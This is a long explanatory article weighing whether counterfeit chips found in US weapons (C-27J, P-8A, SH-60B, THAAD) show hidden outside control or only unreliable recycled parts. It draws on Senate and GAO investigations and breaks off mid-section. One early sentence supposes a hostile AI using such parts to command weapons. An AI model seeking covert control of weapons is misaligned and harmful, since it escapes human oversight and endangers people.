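# Counterfeit Electronics in Military Systems: Unreliable Parts or a Means of Outside Control?

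## What a counterfeit part is, and what a control channel would be

Counterfeit electronic parts are chips and other components sold under a false identity, age, quality or origin. For two decades inspectors and contractors have found them in American weapons and their spare parts. Large defense contractors and their test companies reported about 1,800 suspect cases from a two-year period to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to its hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012). Most of the parts examined closely were old or low-grade chips that had been relabeled and sold for profit.

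Some people conclude from these finds that if fakes can get into a missile or a radar unnoticed, an outsider could already have hidden control of the equipment and could switch it off, or do worse, at a chosen time. The suspected outsider is usually China, though the same reasoning could apply to a hostile AI that wanted to command weapons. Whether the record supports any of this depends on what the parts actually were, and public discussion often goes wrong before reaching that question.

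In 2011, Wired ran a story by Adam Rawnsley about 59,000 microchips that the US Navy had bought and that turned out to be Chinese fakes. Rawnsley added that the chips could have been hacked, and that a hacked chip might shut off a missile in wartime. Business Insider's version presented this possibility as fact, claiming that the chips "had been made with a 'back-door'" and that someone could have shut them down remotely at any time. WeLiveSecurity's *Weapons systems with feet of China clay* (2011) compared the two articles and pointed out the difference. The World's *Hacker alert* (2016) kept the hacking hypothetical when it retold the story.

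### What counts as counterfeit

A counterfeit chip can be a copy, but it can also be a genuine part sold under a false description. For American weapons, the relevant definition is in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook. DFARS's *202.101 Definitions* (2026) treats as counterfeit any unauthorized copy, substitution or alteration that someone has "knowingly mismarked, misidentified, or otherwise misrepresented" as an authentic, unmodified part from its original maker or a source the maker approved. This includes used parts sold as new and parts with false grades, serial numbers, lot numbers, date codes or performance figures. The Department of Defense (2014) limited the definition to electronic parts in a May 2014 rule, so it doesn't cover a fake bolt.

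Under that wording, a chip that Intel made in 1995 and that still works perfectly becomes counterfeit when a dealer prints 2009 on it and sells it as new. The test is whether somebody made a false claim about the part, regardless of what the part does once installed in a radar.

A second term, "suspect counterfeit", appears throughout the record and sounds weaker than it is. In DFARS it means that inspection or testing has raised reasonable doubt that a part is authentic. Test laboratories rarely go further, because by industry convention only the named manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit, as one laboratory explained to the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. A laboratory can therefore find sanding marks, mismatched silicon and a marked date from after the maker stopped producing the chip, and still report the part only as "suspect counterfeit".

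*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) sorts counterfeit parts into seven types, a scheme that is now standard among engineers who study the trade.

A *recycled* part is a genuine chip that someone has taken from scrapped equipment and sold as new. A *remarked* part is a chip whose printed markings someone has replaced to show a newer date, a higher grade or another part number. Many parts are both, since an old chip usually needs a new date before anyone will buy it. Guin and colleagues report that the two types together account for over 80 percent of reported counterfeits.

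An *out-of-spec* part does not meet the limits its seller claims for it. Some are factory rejects that were sold on the open market instead of being incinerated. Others are ordinary commercial chips with a military label. Makers often test military-grade chips from -55 °C to 125 °C, but test most commercial chips at room temperature or around 70 °C. A relabeled commercial chip may therefore work well on a workbench but fail when an aircraft climbs into cold air.

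An *overproduced* part comes from a contract factory that made more chips than its customer ordered and sold the surplus itself, often without the usual testing. A *cloned* part is a new chip that imitates another company's product, made by reverse-engineering the original or using stolen designs. A part with *forged documentation* comes with fake test records or certificates, or sometimes with real ones that belong to a different batch.

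In a *tampered* part, someone has changed what the chip does, whereas all the other types involve a lie about where a chip came from or how good it is. The scheme's tampered category includes the "silicon time bomb", a chip that someone has arranged to fail at a critical moment, and the backdoor, which gives an adversary access to the system or leaks its secrets.

Because this taxonomy includes tampered parts, the sentence "counterfeits can contain backdoors" is true by definition, which is not evidence that any sanded-down memory chip has ever contained one. Specialists disagree about whether tampering is a form of counterfeiting. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, list trojans and counterfeiting as separate threats. Wagner (2019), in *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, describes remarking, reuse, unauthorized production and false approval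 marks as the ways people counterfeit parts, then discusses trojan circuits as a separate security concern. The inventors of the seven-part scheme have themselves treated tampering inconsistently. The 2013 paper's abstract counts tampered parts among the fakes present in the supply chain. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, keep tampering in the taxonomy, but their abstract names only the other six types as "currently infiltrating" the supply chain. Neither taxonomy gives a figure for how common tampered parts are.

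Metaphors add to the confusion between unreliable parts and outside control. Brian Toohey, then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, told senators in 2011 that "a counterfeit semiconductor is a ticking time bomb." He had just described chips weakened by acid and open flames, so he meant that they would break. In academic usage, a "silicon time bomb" is deliberate. Toohey also mixed the two subjects in his written statement. He wrote that a Homeland Security official, Greg Schaffer, had admitted that the Pentagon bought counterfeits with "embedded security risks", but the Schaffer quotation that followed was about imported consumer electronics that came loaded with spyware and the possibility that foreign components might carry it too. In *Dangerous Fakes*, a 2008 BusinessWeek investigation by Grow and colleagues, an official warned that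 counterfeit network equipment "may also contain hidden 'back doors'" but declined to elaborate.

### How a scrapped chip becomes a "new" one

Recycled and remarked chips make up most of the known cases, and two accounts of what happens to them fit together well. One is the Semiconductor Industry Association's white paper *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013). The other is 2011 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee by Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, a distributor that finds and tests hard-to-get parts for defense customers. Sharpe described his July 2008 visit to the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Shantou.

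The raw material is electronic waste from the United States and the rest of the world. Workers pull the circuit boards out of old equipment, heat each board over an open flame until the solder melts, and bang it against something hard so that the chips drop into a bucket. They sort the chips by package and function, then wash them. Sharpe saw used parts drying on a riverbank after being washed in the river. Sharpe also saw women and children sorting chips that workers had emptied from sacks onto the sidewalk, where the July monsoon rain rinsed them.

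Workers then sand the top of the chip, etch it with chemicals or blast it with fine powder until the maker's part number and date code disappear. Sanding leaves scratches, so they cover the surface with a thin layer of epoxy or paint, a step known as blacktopping. They print or laser-etch a logo, a part number and a recent date on the new surface. To hide the marks of earlier soldering, they strip tarnish from the metal pins with acid or replate the pins. The finished chips are offered in Shenzhen's market stalls and on the Internet, then pass through one or more brokers to a buyer who believes they are new.

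Some sellers do even less work. The white paper describes packages that contain the wrong chip, lack internal wiring or have no chip at all. Wagner shows a part labeled as an amplifier that contained a different maker's voltage reference.

The people doing it were open about the reason. Sharpe's interpreter told him that 30 to 40 percent of the parts on sale in the Shenzhen market were fake, and that local manufacturers knowingly bought them to save 70 percent, expecting that up to 15 percent would not work. These are an interpreter's figures, and Sharpe's company makes its money from buyers who worry about fakes. In Shantou he found that people saw the business as a green initiative that gave good used chips a second life. A trader named Lu Weilong told BusinessWeek that his employees sanded commercial chips and relabeled them as military, that everyone in the district did the same, and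 that the dates were "100 percent fake". He explained that the boards were from the 1980s and 1990s, and customers wanted chips made after 2000.

### What heat, moisture and static do to the chip

A chip that has been through this may work when it arrives but fail later. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that fewer than 0.01 percent of legitimate chips ever fail in use, and it describes several ways in which the counterfeiter's treatment makes a chip less reliable than that.

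Pulling a chip off its board can start tiny cracks in the package, the pins or the silicon. The chip may still pass a test, but vibration and temperature swings then lengthen the cracks until a connection fails, perhaps only intermittently at first.

Moisture damages a counterfeit chip when the chip is soldered to a board. Plastic packages absorb water from the air, so legitimate makers bake them dry and seal them in moisture-proof bags. Counterfeiters usually skip one or both steps. The heat of soldering then turns the trapped water to steam, which cracks the package or separates its layers, a failure engineers call popcorning. A false label can make this worse. Older chips with lead in their solder were soldered at peak temperatures of roughly 220 to 235 °C, while lead-free ones take 240 to 260 °C. When a counterfeiter marks an old chip "lead-free", a factory that trusts the label heats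 it more than its materials can stand.

Workers who sand and sort chips without grounding straps let static charge build up on the chips. When a charged chip touches a metal bin, the discharge can slightly damage one of the insulating layers inside it, some of which are about a nanometer thick. A current too small for a test to detect leaks through the weak spot and grows over weeks or months until the chip fails. Acid left over from cleaning the pins works even more slowly, seeping through the package and corroding the circuitry, faster in heat and humidity.

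Sources disagree about how much all this shortens a chip's life. A Boeing engineer told the Senate investigators that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones, which may well be right for a gently handled chip. Xilinx, a chipmaker whose parts the counterfeiters had imitated, answered that such devices might work at first but that it would be "next to impossible to predict what amount of life is remaining." Xilinx and the industry association both profit when buyers avoid the used market, but Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, did not, and he raised a similar concern. He told the committee that a counterfeit can pass every production test and still fail after deployment, because reworking damaged it or because it was near the end of its life when installed.

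Xilinx answered that it cannot predict when such a chip will fail. The counterfeiter who sanded the chip cannot predict this either, so he cannot use its failure to control when a system breaks down.

### Why the military buys from brokers

Chips of unknown history end up in missiles partly because the original chips go out of production. A maker may produce a chip for 18 months, while the weapon that uses it stays in service for 18 years or longer. Ted Glum, who directed the Pentagon's microelectronics office, said that the defense community is "critically reliant on a technology that obsoletes itself every 18 months." The military buys less than one percent of the world's semiconductors, so it cannot persuade anyone to keep a production line open. Replacing an old chip with a modern one is also difficult because, as Guin and colleagues noted in 2014, it requires significant requalification.

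That leaves the repair depot looking for an *obsolete part*, one that its manufacturer no longer makes. DFARS uses the term more strictly, for a part that neither the original manufacturer nor an authorized aftermarket manufacturer can supply. The sellers who have such parts are often *independent distributors*, or brokers, who resell chips without the maker's authorization. Some are serious businesses with laboratories, but when Toohey's association looked up the addresses of a few randomly chosen Pentagon suppliers, it found that some were selling from an apartment or a farmhouse.

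Obsolescence is only part of the explanation. Wagner writes, without citing a count, that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate parts still in production, and he blames loose control of a supply chain with many outsourced links. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that authorized aftermarket firms hold billions of discontinued chips, many ready for immediate delivery, and that buyers often do not know this. The association's members gain when sales move to authorized channels. Even so, both claims suggest that buyers probably made some of the broker purchases behind the famous cases because of price, haste or ignorance, in a system that rewarded the lowest bid.

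### Implants, triggers and control channels

The process at Shantou does not change the circuit inside the chip. Sanding and printing alone would not let an outsider command a weapon through one of its parts.

Outside control of a device first requires a *malicious implant*, which is circuitry or code that someone has deliberately added to make the device act against its owner. Engineers also call an implant in a chip a hardware trojan. The implant needs a *trigger*, the signal, date or condition that makes it act. If an outside agent can use the implant to choose when and how the device acts, the agent has a *control channel*. *Latent control* is a control channel in fielded equipment that nobody has used yet. On the alarming reading, the counterfeit cases are instances of latent control.

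Two cars fail to start on the same morning. One has a worn-out battery that a garage sold as new. The other has a radio-operated switch hidden in its ignition, and somebody pressed the button at seven o'clock. To the drivers, the two faults seem identical. But the garage owner could not have chosen the morning, probably doesn't know that the car failed, and cannot restart it from a distance. The person with the button can choose when the car stops, knows that it has stopped, and can restart it. If the same switch is in a thousand cars, that person can stop them all at once.

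Real implants may not fit neatly into either category. An implant that only copies secrets and sends them out harms the equipment's owner without giving anyone command of the equipment. An implant set to act on a fixed date lets its maker choose when it acts, but only once, at the factory, and the maker cannot call it off if the war starts a year late.

Changing a chip's circuitry means changing its design or the masks that print the design onto silicon, so the obvious places to add an implant are the design house and the factory. Guin and colleagues nevertheless mark tampering as possible at every stage of a chip's life, including the scrap stage. This is worth taking seriously because memory and programmable chips hold code or settings that someone with the right equipment may be able to rewrite without changing the circuitry. Wagner singles out programmable devices as the most likely place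 for a trojan. A recycler could do this, but it would take skill and a motive that ordinary recycling work, such as washing chips in a river, does not require.

### Five questions to ask of each case

A few facts distinguish a bad part from a hidden switch, and they are worth looking for whenever a counterfeit is found in military equipment.

1. **What was the part, physically?** An old chip with a false date, an empty package and a newly made chip with extra circuitry are all "counterfeit" in someone's vocabulary. Only the last could hold a hardware trojan.

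2. **Who altered it, and why?** A trader who wants military prices for commercial chips has no use for an implant, which would cost money and add nothing to the price.

3. **Did the seller know where it would go?** Anyone who means to sabotage a particular weapon has to get the part into that weapon. A dealer who lists chips on the Internet for whoever wants them has no say in whether they end up in a missile or a vacuum cleaner.

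4. **What did its failure do, or what would it have done?** This is the measure of the harm, and it can be very large with no enemy involved.

5. **Could an outsider have chosen when or how it acted?** A yes requires an implant and a trigger that the outsider could set or reach. A part can kill the person who depends on it and still get a no here.

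## Four weapons traced by the Senate inquiry of 2011 and 2012

The Senate committee that gathered the 1,800 suspect cases also traced some of them from the weapon back to the seller. These traced cases make it possible to ask the five questions about particular aircraft and missiles, and to see which questions can be answered from the evidence.

Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, and Senator John McCain, its senior Republican, announced the inquiry in March 2011. Their staff collected the cases by asking contractors and test companies what they had found. According to *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components*, an article in the aviation publication AIN, the answers covered 2009 and 2010 and involved more than a million individual parts. In its May 2012 summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) counted more than 650 companies that had supplied the parts.

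The staff then chose about 100 of the cases and traced the parts in each back through the supply chain. They read more than 100,000 pages of purchase orders, invoices, test reports and failure analyses, and asked resellers where they had bought the parts. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China, and almost all the others led to companies in Britain and Canada known to resell parts from China.

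Levin did not explain how the staff picked their 100 cases, so the 70 percent may not hold for the other 1,700. "Led to China" means only that the paperwork ended at a company there, usually a trading company, which may have bought the parts from somebody else. The staff wanted to trace the parts further, so Levin wrote to the Chinese ambassador about a visit. An embassy official replied that an unfavorable result could damage relations between the two countries. In June the staff flew to Hong Kong, which required no visa, and asked again to enter the mainland, but China refused.

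The committee never saw a workshop, and Levin's account of the cases does not name the people who sanded, relabeled or made the parts. One therefore has to infer who altered a part, and why, from its condition and its sellers' behavior.

The Senate Armed Services Committee held its hearing on November 8, 2011, and released its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), on May 21, 2012. The four cases below include the three cases the committee investigated in depth and a missile defense interceptor, which came up at the hearing mainly because of the cost of repairing it.

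### The cockpit displays of the C-27J and C-130J

The C-27J is a military transport plane. At the time of the hearing, the Air Force had ordered 38 and received 11, and two were flying in Afghanistan. Screens in the cockpit show the pilot engine status, fuel, location and warnings. L-3 Display Systems, a division of the defense contractor L-3 Communications, made these screens for the C-27J and other aircraft, including the larger C-130J transport.

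In June 2010 a memory chip in one of these displays failed on a military aircraft in service. By November L-3 had noticed that the same type of chip was also failing more often in its own plant, where the failure rate had risen from 8.5 percent to 27 percent. L-3 sent the chip from the aircraft and others from the same lot to a laboratory, which found several abnormalities, including a blacktopped surface, and called the chips suspect counterfeit.

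The chips were supposed to be Samsung video memory, which stores the image a screen displays. Samsung told the committee that nobody could expect parts with those abnormalities to work properly, "or at all".

By then the suspect chips were in hundreds of displays for the C-27J, the C-130J, the C-17 transport and the Marine Corps' CH-46 helicopter. Levin put the number at more than 500. Defense Industry Daily quotes the final report as saying that L-3 sold more than 500 displays containing the chips, while Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the same report as saying that L-3 had installed them in more than 400.

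The chips had come from Hong Dark Electronic Trade, a company in Shenzhen, through the California distributor Global IC Trading Group. Before the sale, Hong Dark sent the distributor 18 chips it had chosen for testing, and all 18 passed as authentic. Hong Dark then sold more than 10,000, which L-3 could accept without further testing under its rules at the time.

A seller can cheat simply by choosing which parts are tested. Levin described a more elaborate method, which the trade calls sprinkling. Manufacturers often buy small chips on reels of tape, and typically test a few from the beginning, middle and end of each reel. A counterfeiter can cut up a reel of good parts and splice the pieces into those three places on several reels of fakes.

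The 18 good chips make it hard to believe that everyone who handled the lot thought it was genuine, since somebody seems to have known which chips would pass. This is good evidence of fraud, but a saboteur would also want to get past the test. The failure rate points to fraud rather than sabotage. Someone who just wanted to be paid for 10,000 chips needed only the first 18 to work, but a saboteur needs his chips to work normally until the day he wants to use them. If more than a quarter of them fail while the displays are still in the factory, engineers will start asking questions, as L-3's did.

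L-3 had run into a similar problem earlier. Its vice president for procurement, Ralph DeNino, told the committee about a chip in the same displays, marked as made by the chipmaker Lattice. An approved distributor had sold it with a test report indicating that it was authentic. L-3 discovered the problem by luck when it sent the chips to a shop to have their pins recoated with solder, which is routine even for genuine parts. The shop had trouble recoating them, and when L-3 asked Lattice why, Lattice replied that the chips were counterfeit. By May 2010, L-3 had replaced them in the Air Force's planes.

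Hong Dark sold far more than the display chips. In 2009 and 2010 it made nearly 30 shipments to Global IC, totaling more than 28,000 parts, which Global IC sold to divisions of L-3. By the time of the hearing, L-3 and the committee knew that at least 14,000 were suspect. Neither knew whether the rest were authentic, and L-3 had not yet determined which weapons contained them.

The Air Force later found that Hong Dark had put about 84,000 suspect parts into the military supply chain. Some went into collision-avoidance equipment intended for the C-5 and C-12 aircraft and the Global Hawk drone. Others went into assemblies for the P-3 patrol plane and a Special Operations helicopter, and into equipment such as a guided artillery shell, a submarine imaging system and the Stryker armored vehicle. The Air Force suspended the company in January 2012, according to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit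 US Military Electronics*.

That list is alarming to anyone who worries about sabotage, because parts from one trading company in Shenzhen regularly reached a great many American weapons. But it also looks like the customer list of a dealer who sold whatever he could to whoever ordered it. Levin's account contains no sign that Hong Dark knew which aircraft its chips would end up in, and there were at least two companies between it and any of them.

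The suspect parts caused the one failure in service and a great deal of trouble in L-3's plant. The fear was that a screen might lose data or go blank in flight. DeNino said that L-3 had reviewed the C-27J's failure records up to the summer of 2011 and found no abnormal failures or loss of performance from the suspect parts. L-3 had reason to say so, since it was answering for its own product, but its statement is compatible with Levin's because Levin did not say that the aircraft with the failed chip was a C-27J.

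L-3 planned to replace the memory chips during each plane's scheduled maintenance, or sooner if one failed. That was reasonable for chips that might wear out early, but it would have been strange if an enemy could switch them off. Neither the laboratory findings nor L-3's account describes any way for an outsider to choose when a display failed.

### The ice detector of the P-8A

The P-8A Poseidon is a Boeing 737 airliner adapted for the US Navy to hunt submarines and ships. In December 2009 an ice detection module failed on Boeing's flight line. Technicians found that a chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling around inside the module.

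BAE Systems, which made the ice detection system, examined the chip and dozens of others from the same lot. It concluded that they were used parts made to look new, probably by sanding off the old markings and printing new ones. Many had bent pins, and their markings did not match. Some were different sizes, although chips of one type from one lot should be nearly identical. These differences suggest that somebody gathered the chips from several places and sold them as a set.

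According to AIN, the chip was a *field-programmable gate array* originally made by Xilinx, which no longer produced it. This kind of chip leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic, and the buyer loads a design into it that determines what circuit it will be.

Of the four cases, this one involves the most worrying type of chip, since Wagner had named programmable devices as the likeliest place for a trojan. But BAE, not the seller, chose the design its ice detectors would run, and loading that design would ordinarily replace anything left from the chip's earlier use. An implant would survive this only if it were in the underlying circuitry, which sanding the outside of the package does not change. Everything BAE reported about these chips was a sign of reuse.

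An affiliate of A Access Electronics sold the chips to Abacus Technologies in Florida, which paid for them through a bank in Shenzhen. Abacus sold them to Tandex Test Labs in California, which BAE had hired both to find the chips and to screen them for fakes. Tandex supplied BAE with about 300 of them between the fall of 2008 and the spring of 2009. It inspected the first 50 and sent the other 250 or so without inspecting them.

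BAE might have chosen Tandex because it was a test laboratory. The purchase included the precaution that experts recommend, but it failed because Tandex did only one-sixth of the testing.

Besides those that went to the Navy, seven ice detection modules with suspect chips ended up on commercial 737s, whose operators later received warnings. Someone in Shenzhen trying to disable American patrol planes would also have disabled airliners, and could not have chosen which modules went where. The resale of old Xilinx chips for money is enough to explain the chips' route and condition.

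BAE warned Boeing in January 2010 that the parts were unacceptable and that Boeing should replace them. BAE's engineers thought the parts would be unreliable over the long term. Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 17, 2011, after the committee had begun to ask about the chips. It marked the message "Priority: Critical" and said the Navy should replace the part immediately. The Navy replied that contractors must report counterfeit material at once.

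In this case, an ice detection module failed on the ground. Levin did not report a failure in flight, but he pointed out that the module could not do its job without the chip. A chip that works loose at the wrong moment might leave a crew without a warning of ice on the aircraft. That is a serious danger, but the seller could not have chosen when the chip would fail.

### The targeting sight of the SH-60B

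The third case involves the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter that flies from cruisers, destroyers and frigates to find and attack ships and submarines. Its infrared sight, supplied by Raytheon, lets the crew see at night and contains the laser that guides its Hellfire missiles. Each sight has a filter that protects the equipment from electrical interference, and three of these filters contained transistors that the inquiry identified as suspect.

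The staff traced the transistors through six sales:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a distributor in Britain.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse, a company in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them in April 2008 to Thomson Broadcast, a company in Massachusetts.
4. Thomson did not use them. It sent them as electronic scrap, in a batch of 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group, or TCG, a company that both recycles electronics and sells parts.
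5. TCG thought that the transistors were in their original packaging, so it sold them as new. Texas Spectrum Electronics, a defense subcontractor, bought them in July 2010.
6. Texas Spectrum built them into filters and sold the filters to Raytheon, which installed them in three sights. One of the sights went to the USS Gridley, a ship in the Pacific Fleet.

Five companies had owned the transistors before the subcontractor did. As evidence of the first sale, Levin cited Pivotal's own answer that it had bought the parts from Huajie.

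After the sale to Texas Spectrum, TCG tried to sell more transistors from the same lot to two other customers, but both turned them down because of their condition. One customer had hired a laboratory, which called the parts suspect counterfeit. TCG learned of the result but did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee's staff told it, and it alerted the Navy on September 8, 2011.

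Nobody established what the transistors were. They carried the name of Fairchild Semiconductor, but the company wrote to the committee on October 25, 2011, that it believed they were "not Fairchild Semiconductor devices". In the P-8A, by contrast, the evidence pointed to genuine Xilinx chips that had been used before.

Two ordinary explanations fit Fairchild's letter. Somebody may have printed Fairchild's name on another company's transistor, perhaps a cheaper one, which would make it a remarked part. Or somebody may have manufactured an imitation, which would make it a cloned part. Either could earn a profit, but the manufacturer of a cloned part could also have changed the circuit, which a recycler who only sands and reprints parts could not do.

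The transistors' history makes deliberate targeting very hard to believe. A saboteur in Shenzhen would have had to foresee that a company in Massachusetts would buy the transistors, leave them unused and throw them out more than two years before they reached a filter. He would also have had to foresee that the recycler would sell them as new, and that one of its customers would make filters for Navy helicopters. At most, he could have doctored a large number of transistors and released them into the open market in the hope that some would reach a weapon, without knowing which ones did.

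A transistor is also a poor place to hide a control channel. On its own it is a switch or an amplifier, generally with three connections, and it runs no program. It would need additional circuitry to receive and recognize a secret signal. There might have been room for that circuitry, since Levin described the transistors in night vision systems as the size of paper clips. But an implant in the filter's transistors would still need a way to receive signals from its maker, and nothing in Levin's account suggests one.

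The account of this case mentions no failure in service. The Navy told the committee that a faulty filter could have disabled the sight, and that without the sight the helicopter could not have flown missions against ships with its Hellfire missiles. The crew would also have found it harder to avoid hazards and identify targets at night.

The answers are less complete for the SH-60B than for the other aircraft. It is unknown what the transistors were or who made them. The company in Shenzhen almost certainly did not know where they would end up. It is very unlikely that an outsider could control the sight through them, but this is a judgment based on the route and the type of part, and no one has shown it from the transistors themselves. If one of the four cases is to be kept open, it should be this one.

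### The mission computer of the THAAD missile

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD, shoots down ballistic missiles as they descend toward their targets. In September 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned that mission computers for its interceptors contained suspect counterfeit memory chips. The agency told the committee that if the chips had failed, the interceptor would probably have failed too.

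Levin and General O'Reilly, the agency's director, gave somewhat different accounts of how the chips got in. Levin said Honeywell bought them from an independent distributor, installed them in the computers and sold the computers to Lockheed Martin, which supplied them to the agency. O'Reilly, answering a question from McCain, said the problem was at Orbital, a subcontractor that built the interceptor's booster. Neither named the distributor or said where it got the chips. This case therefore lacks the trail that the committee followed for the three aircraft.

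O'Reilly explained that the fault came to light after a contractor bought a large lot of parts and one out of several hundred did not perform correctly in testing, which made the whole lot suspect. His written statement describes what appears to be the same case. More than 1,700 read-only memory parts had come from an unauthorized distributor, with several different date codes and signs of previous use. Contractors removed and replaced almost 800 that were already in assembled hardware.

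Read-only memory usually stores the instructions that a computer runs, so someone who could alter its contents might alter what the computer does. In principle, this makes a memory chip a much better place than a transistor to hide a means of outside control. The written statement mentions no altered contents. It lists problems with the date codes and signs of use, the same sort of evidence that BAE found on its Xilinx chips. The seller seems to have been selling old parts as new. The record does not name him, so it is impossible to say whether he knew that the chips were going into an interceptor.

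O'Reilly told McCain that one of the affected computers had already flown in a flight test, but that the agency knew of no failure caused by a counterfeit part. He put the cost of repairs at $2.74 million. With about 800 parts to replace, that is more than $3,400 per part, though he said a part of this kind might cost $2.

The government paid that bill because Lockheed Martin's ten-year-old contract lacked the agency's newer clause holding contractors responsible for buying from unauthorized sellers without permission. O'Reilly said he could still consider the matter when deciding Lockheed's performance fee. Levin saw the case as the clearest argument for changing the purchasing rules so that contractors would pay to replace counterfeits under any type of contract.

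The THAAD case was one of seven incidents that the agency had found since 2006. In another, a voltage regulator gave wrong readings in a test. Its outer markings did not match the drawing, and the silicon inside varied from part to part. In a third, two test failures led investigators to a counterfeit amplifier that affected 20 assemblies. In a fourth, a stockroom search found 67 frequency synthesizers that someone had relabeled and sold as new, before any were installed. The other three involved telemetry equipment, which sends back data during flight tests. All seven began with parts from unauthorized distributors.

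In June 2009, O'Reilly banned the use of such distributors without his agency's approval. His inspectors then visited 51 of them and rated 61 percent a moderate or high risk. These ratings reflected the distributors' record-keeping and stock control as much as the parts they sold.

O'Reilly said it was of "little consequence" to his agency whether somebody had knowingly misrepresented a part, because the agency had to replace it either way. When Levin asked where the telemetry parts came from, O'Reilly said he did not know and that the agency had referred the matter to the Pentagon's contract managers and criminal investigators. This division of labor may be the only reason no culprit was named in the THAAD case.

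### What the witnesses said about tampering

Senator Scott Brown of Massachusetts asked how likely it was that the counterfeits were a deliberate attempt to breach American equipment and gain a tactical advantage, and not only a way to make money. Timothy Persons, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, replied that intent was outside the scope of his office's investigation.

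Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire said that the counterfeiters' motive seemed to be profit, but asked whether something so easy might become a way to carry out sabotage or espionage. Richard Hillman, who led the GAO's undercover purchases of parts, answered that other motives were certainly possible, but that the sellers his investigators had dealt with looked to him like a "boiler room operation", ready to supply parts of unknown authenticity to anyone who paid. He agreed with Ayotte that the weakness could have far-reaching consequences.

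O'Reilly went furthest, telling the committee there was a risk that counterfeit parts contained malicious functions that somebody could activate to disable a critical component of the missile defense system. In his written statement, he added that an enemy might build hidden functions into a part to disable a system or steal information, and that these would be difficult to find. He based this on the growing sophistication of counterfeiters. He did not say that his agency had found such a part, and none of the seven incidents he described involved one. In the same statement, he called reduced reliability the "predominant threat" from counterfeits in missile defense.

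O'Reilly's warning deserves to be taken seriously, because he was responsible for the interceptors, had nothing to sell, and had examined his suppliers more closely than most. But he was describing something that could happen. Quoting his warning as a finding about the THAAD computers repeats the mistake Business Insider made with the Navy's microchips.

The industry witnesses said less about tampering. Brian Toohey of the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that his members and the Pentagon were about to draft purchasing rules to keep out counterfeits as well as products with "embedded malware and back doors", wording that treats the two as separate problems. Raytheon's prepared statement called counterfeits a real threat to national security and attributed them to supply and demand, while L-3's attributed them to obsolescence. Neither statement mentioned tampering.

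The committee's eight published conclusions cover the source of the parts, the performance and safety of the equipment, weak testing, poor reporting, and who should pay. They do not mention outside control. The fourth is that counterfeits can put national security at risk, and its examples, THAAD and the SH-60B, are of equipment that might have stopped working.

The committee concluded that the Chinese government had failed to act against the open trade in counterfeit parts. Thomas Sharpe, a distributor who had visited Shantou, told the senators that the authorities could not have missed it. When asked whether the authorities were complicit, Hillman said that his investigation had not covered the question. Letting people sell fakes is very different from choosing which fakes go into which aircraft, and the committee did not conclude that Beijing had done the latter.

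The lack of any reported implant is informative only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. The laboratory that examined the GAO's purchases used X-rays, chemical tests and microscopes, and opened some of the chips to compare the silicon inside. Such tests are good at finding old chips, wrong chips and mixed lots. They could expose a crude substitute, but a small addition to an otherwise correct circuit would be much harder to see. The committee found that some companies accepted parts after only basic functional testing, which checks whether a chip does its job. A chip with a dormant implant would pass because it would work normally until somebody triggered it.

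## What the sellers did: undercover purchases and the VisionTech prosecution

The Senate staff traced paperwork to trading companies in China but could not question anyone there. Two other investigations dealt with sellers directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as a customer and ordered military chips over the Internet, and federal prosecutors charged the people behind VisionTech Components, a small Florida company that sold Chinese counterfeits to the Navy and its contractors.

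### Ordering parts that never existed

GAO's investigators worked for the same Senate committee from August 2011 to February 2012. They invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and a listing in the government's register of contractors, and applied to join three Internet platforms where brokers advertise hard-to-find parts. One platform let them in without all the documents it had asked for. Another let them in after they sent the documents and some made-up business references. The third turned them down. None of the platforms contacted the references.

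The investigators then placed three kinds of order. In some, they gave the real part numbers of obsolete or rare chips. In others, they gave a real part number but asked for a date code from after the manufacturer had stopped making the part. In the rest, they gave part numbers that no manufacturer had assigned. They always asked for new parts in their original packaging.

Offers came from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. GAO bought from the first of the lowest-priced vendors to supply enough information to complete a purchase. It made 16 purchases from 13 vendors, all in China. GAO had only preliminary results at the November 2011 hearing. Its final report, *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), found that none of the 16 purchases was legitimate. All seven obsolete or rare parts and all five parts with impossible dates were suspect counterfeit. GAO called the other four "bogus" because vendors had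 shipped them to fill orders for part numbers that didn't exist.

One of the real part numbers belonged to a voltage regulator found in the F/A-18E fighter and Los Angeles-class submarines. Another belonged to a memory chip that the military had used in at least 41 weapon systems, including the Trident submarine.

GAO sent the 12 parts with real numbers to SMT Corporation, the company whose vice president, Thomas Sharpe, had described the Shantou workshops to the senators. SMT had nine tests and ran between seven and nine of them on each part, since some tests don't suit some packages. Its staff:

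- inspected the chips by eye and under an electron microscope for signs of sanding;
- applied two kinds of solvent to lift off false surfaces and markings;
- measured the packages;
- checked which metals were in the pins, and whether the pins took solder;
- X-rayed the chips, then opened some to read the markings on the silicon.

All 12 parts failed visual inspection. However, 11 had the right dimensions and 11 took solder properly, so a factory could have put most of them on a board without noticing anything wrong. One batch sold as memory chips contained silicon marked with a competitor's name and a different part number, with a 1986 copyright on one piece and a 1992 copyright on another. On a different chip, a solvent uncovered the remains of another manufacturer's name and part number. A voltage regulator was dated 2008, although its manufacturer had announced the end of that type's production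 in 2001.

SMT had a commercial interest in finding fakes, but the manufacturers confirmed that several of the dates were impossible, and silicon from a competitor is hard to explain in a genuine part.

### What a bogus order reveals about the seller

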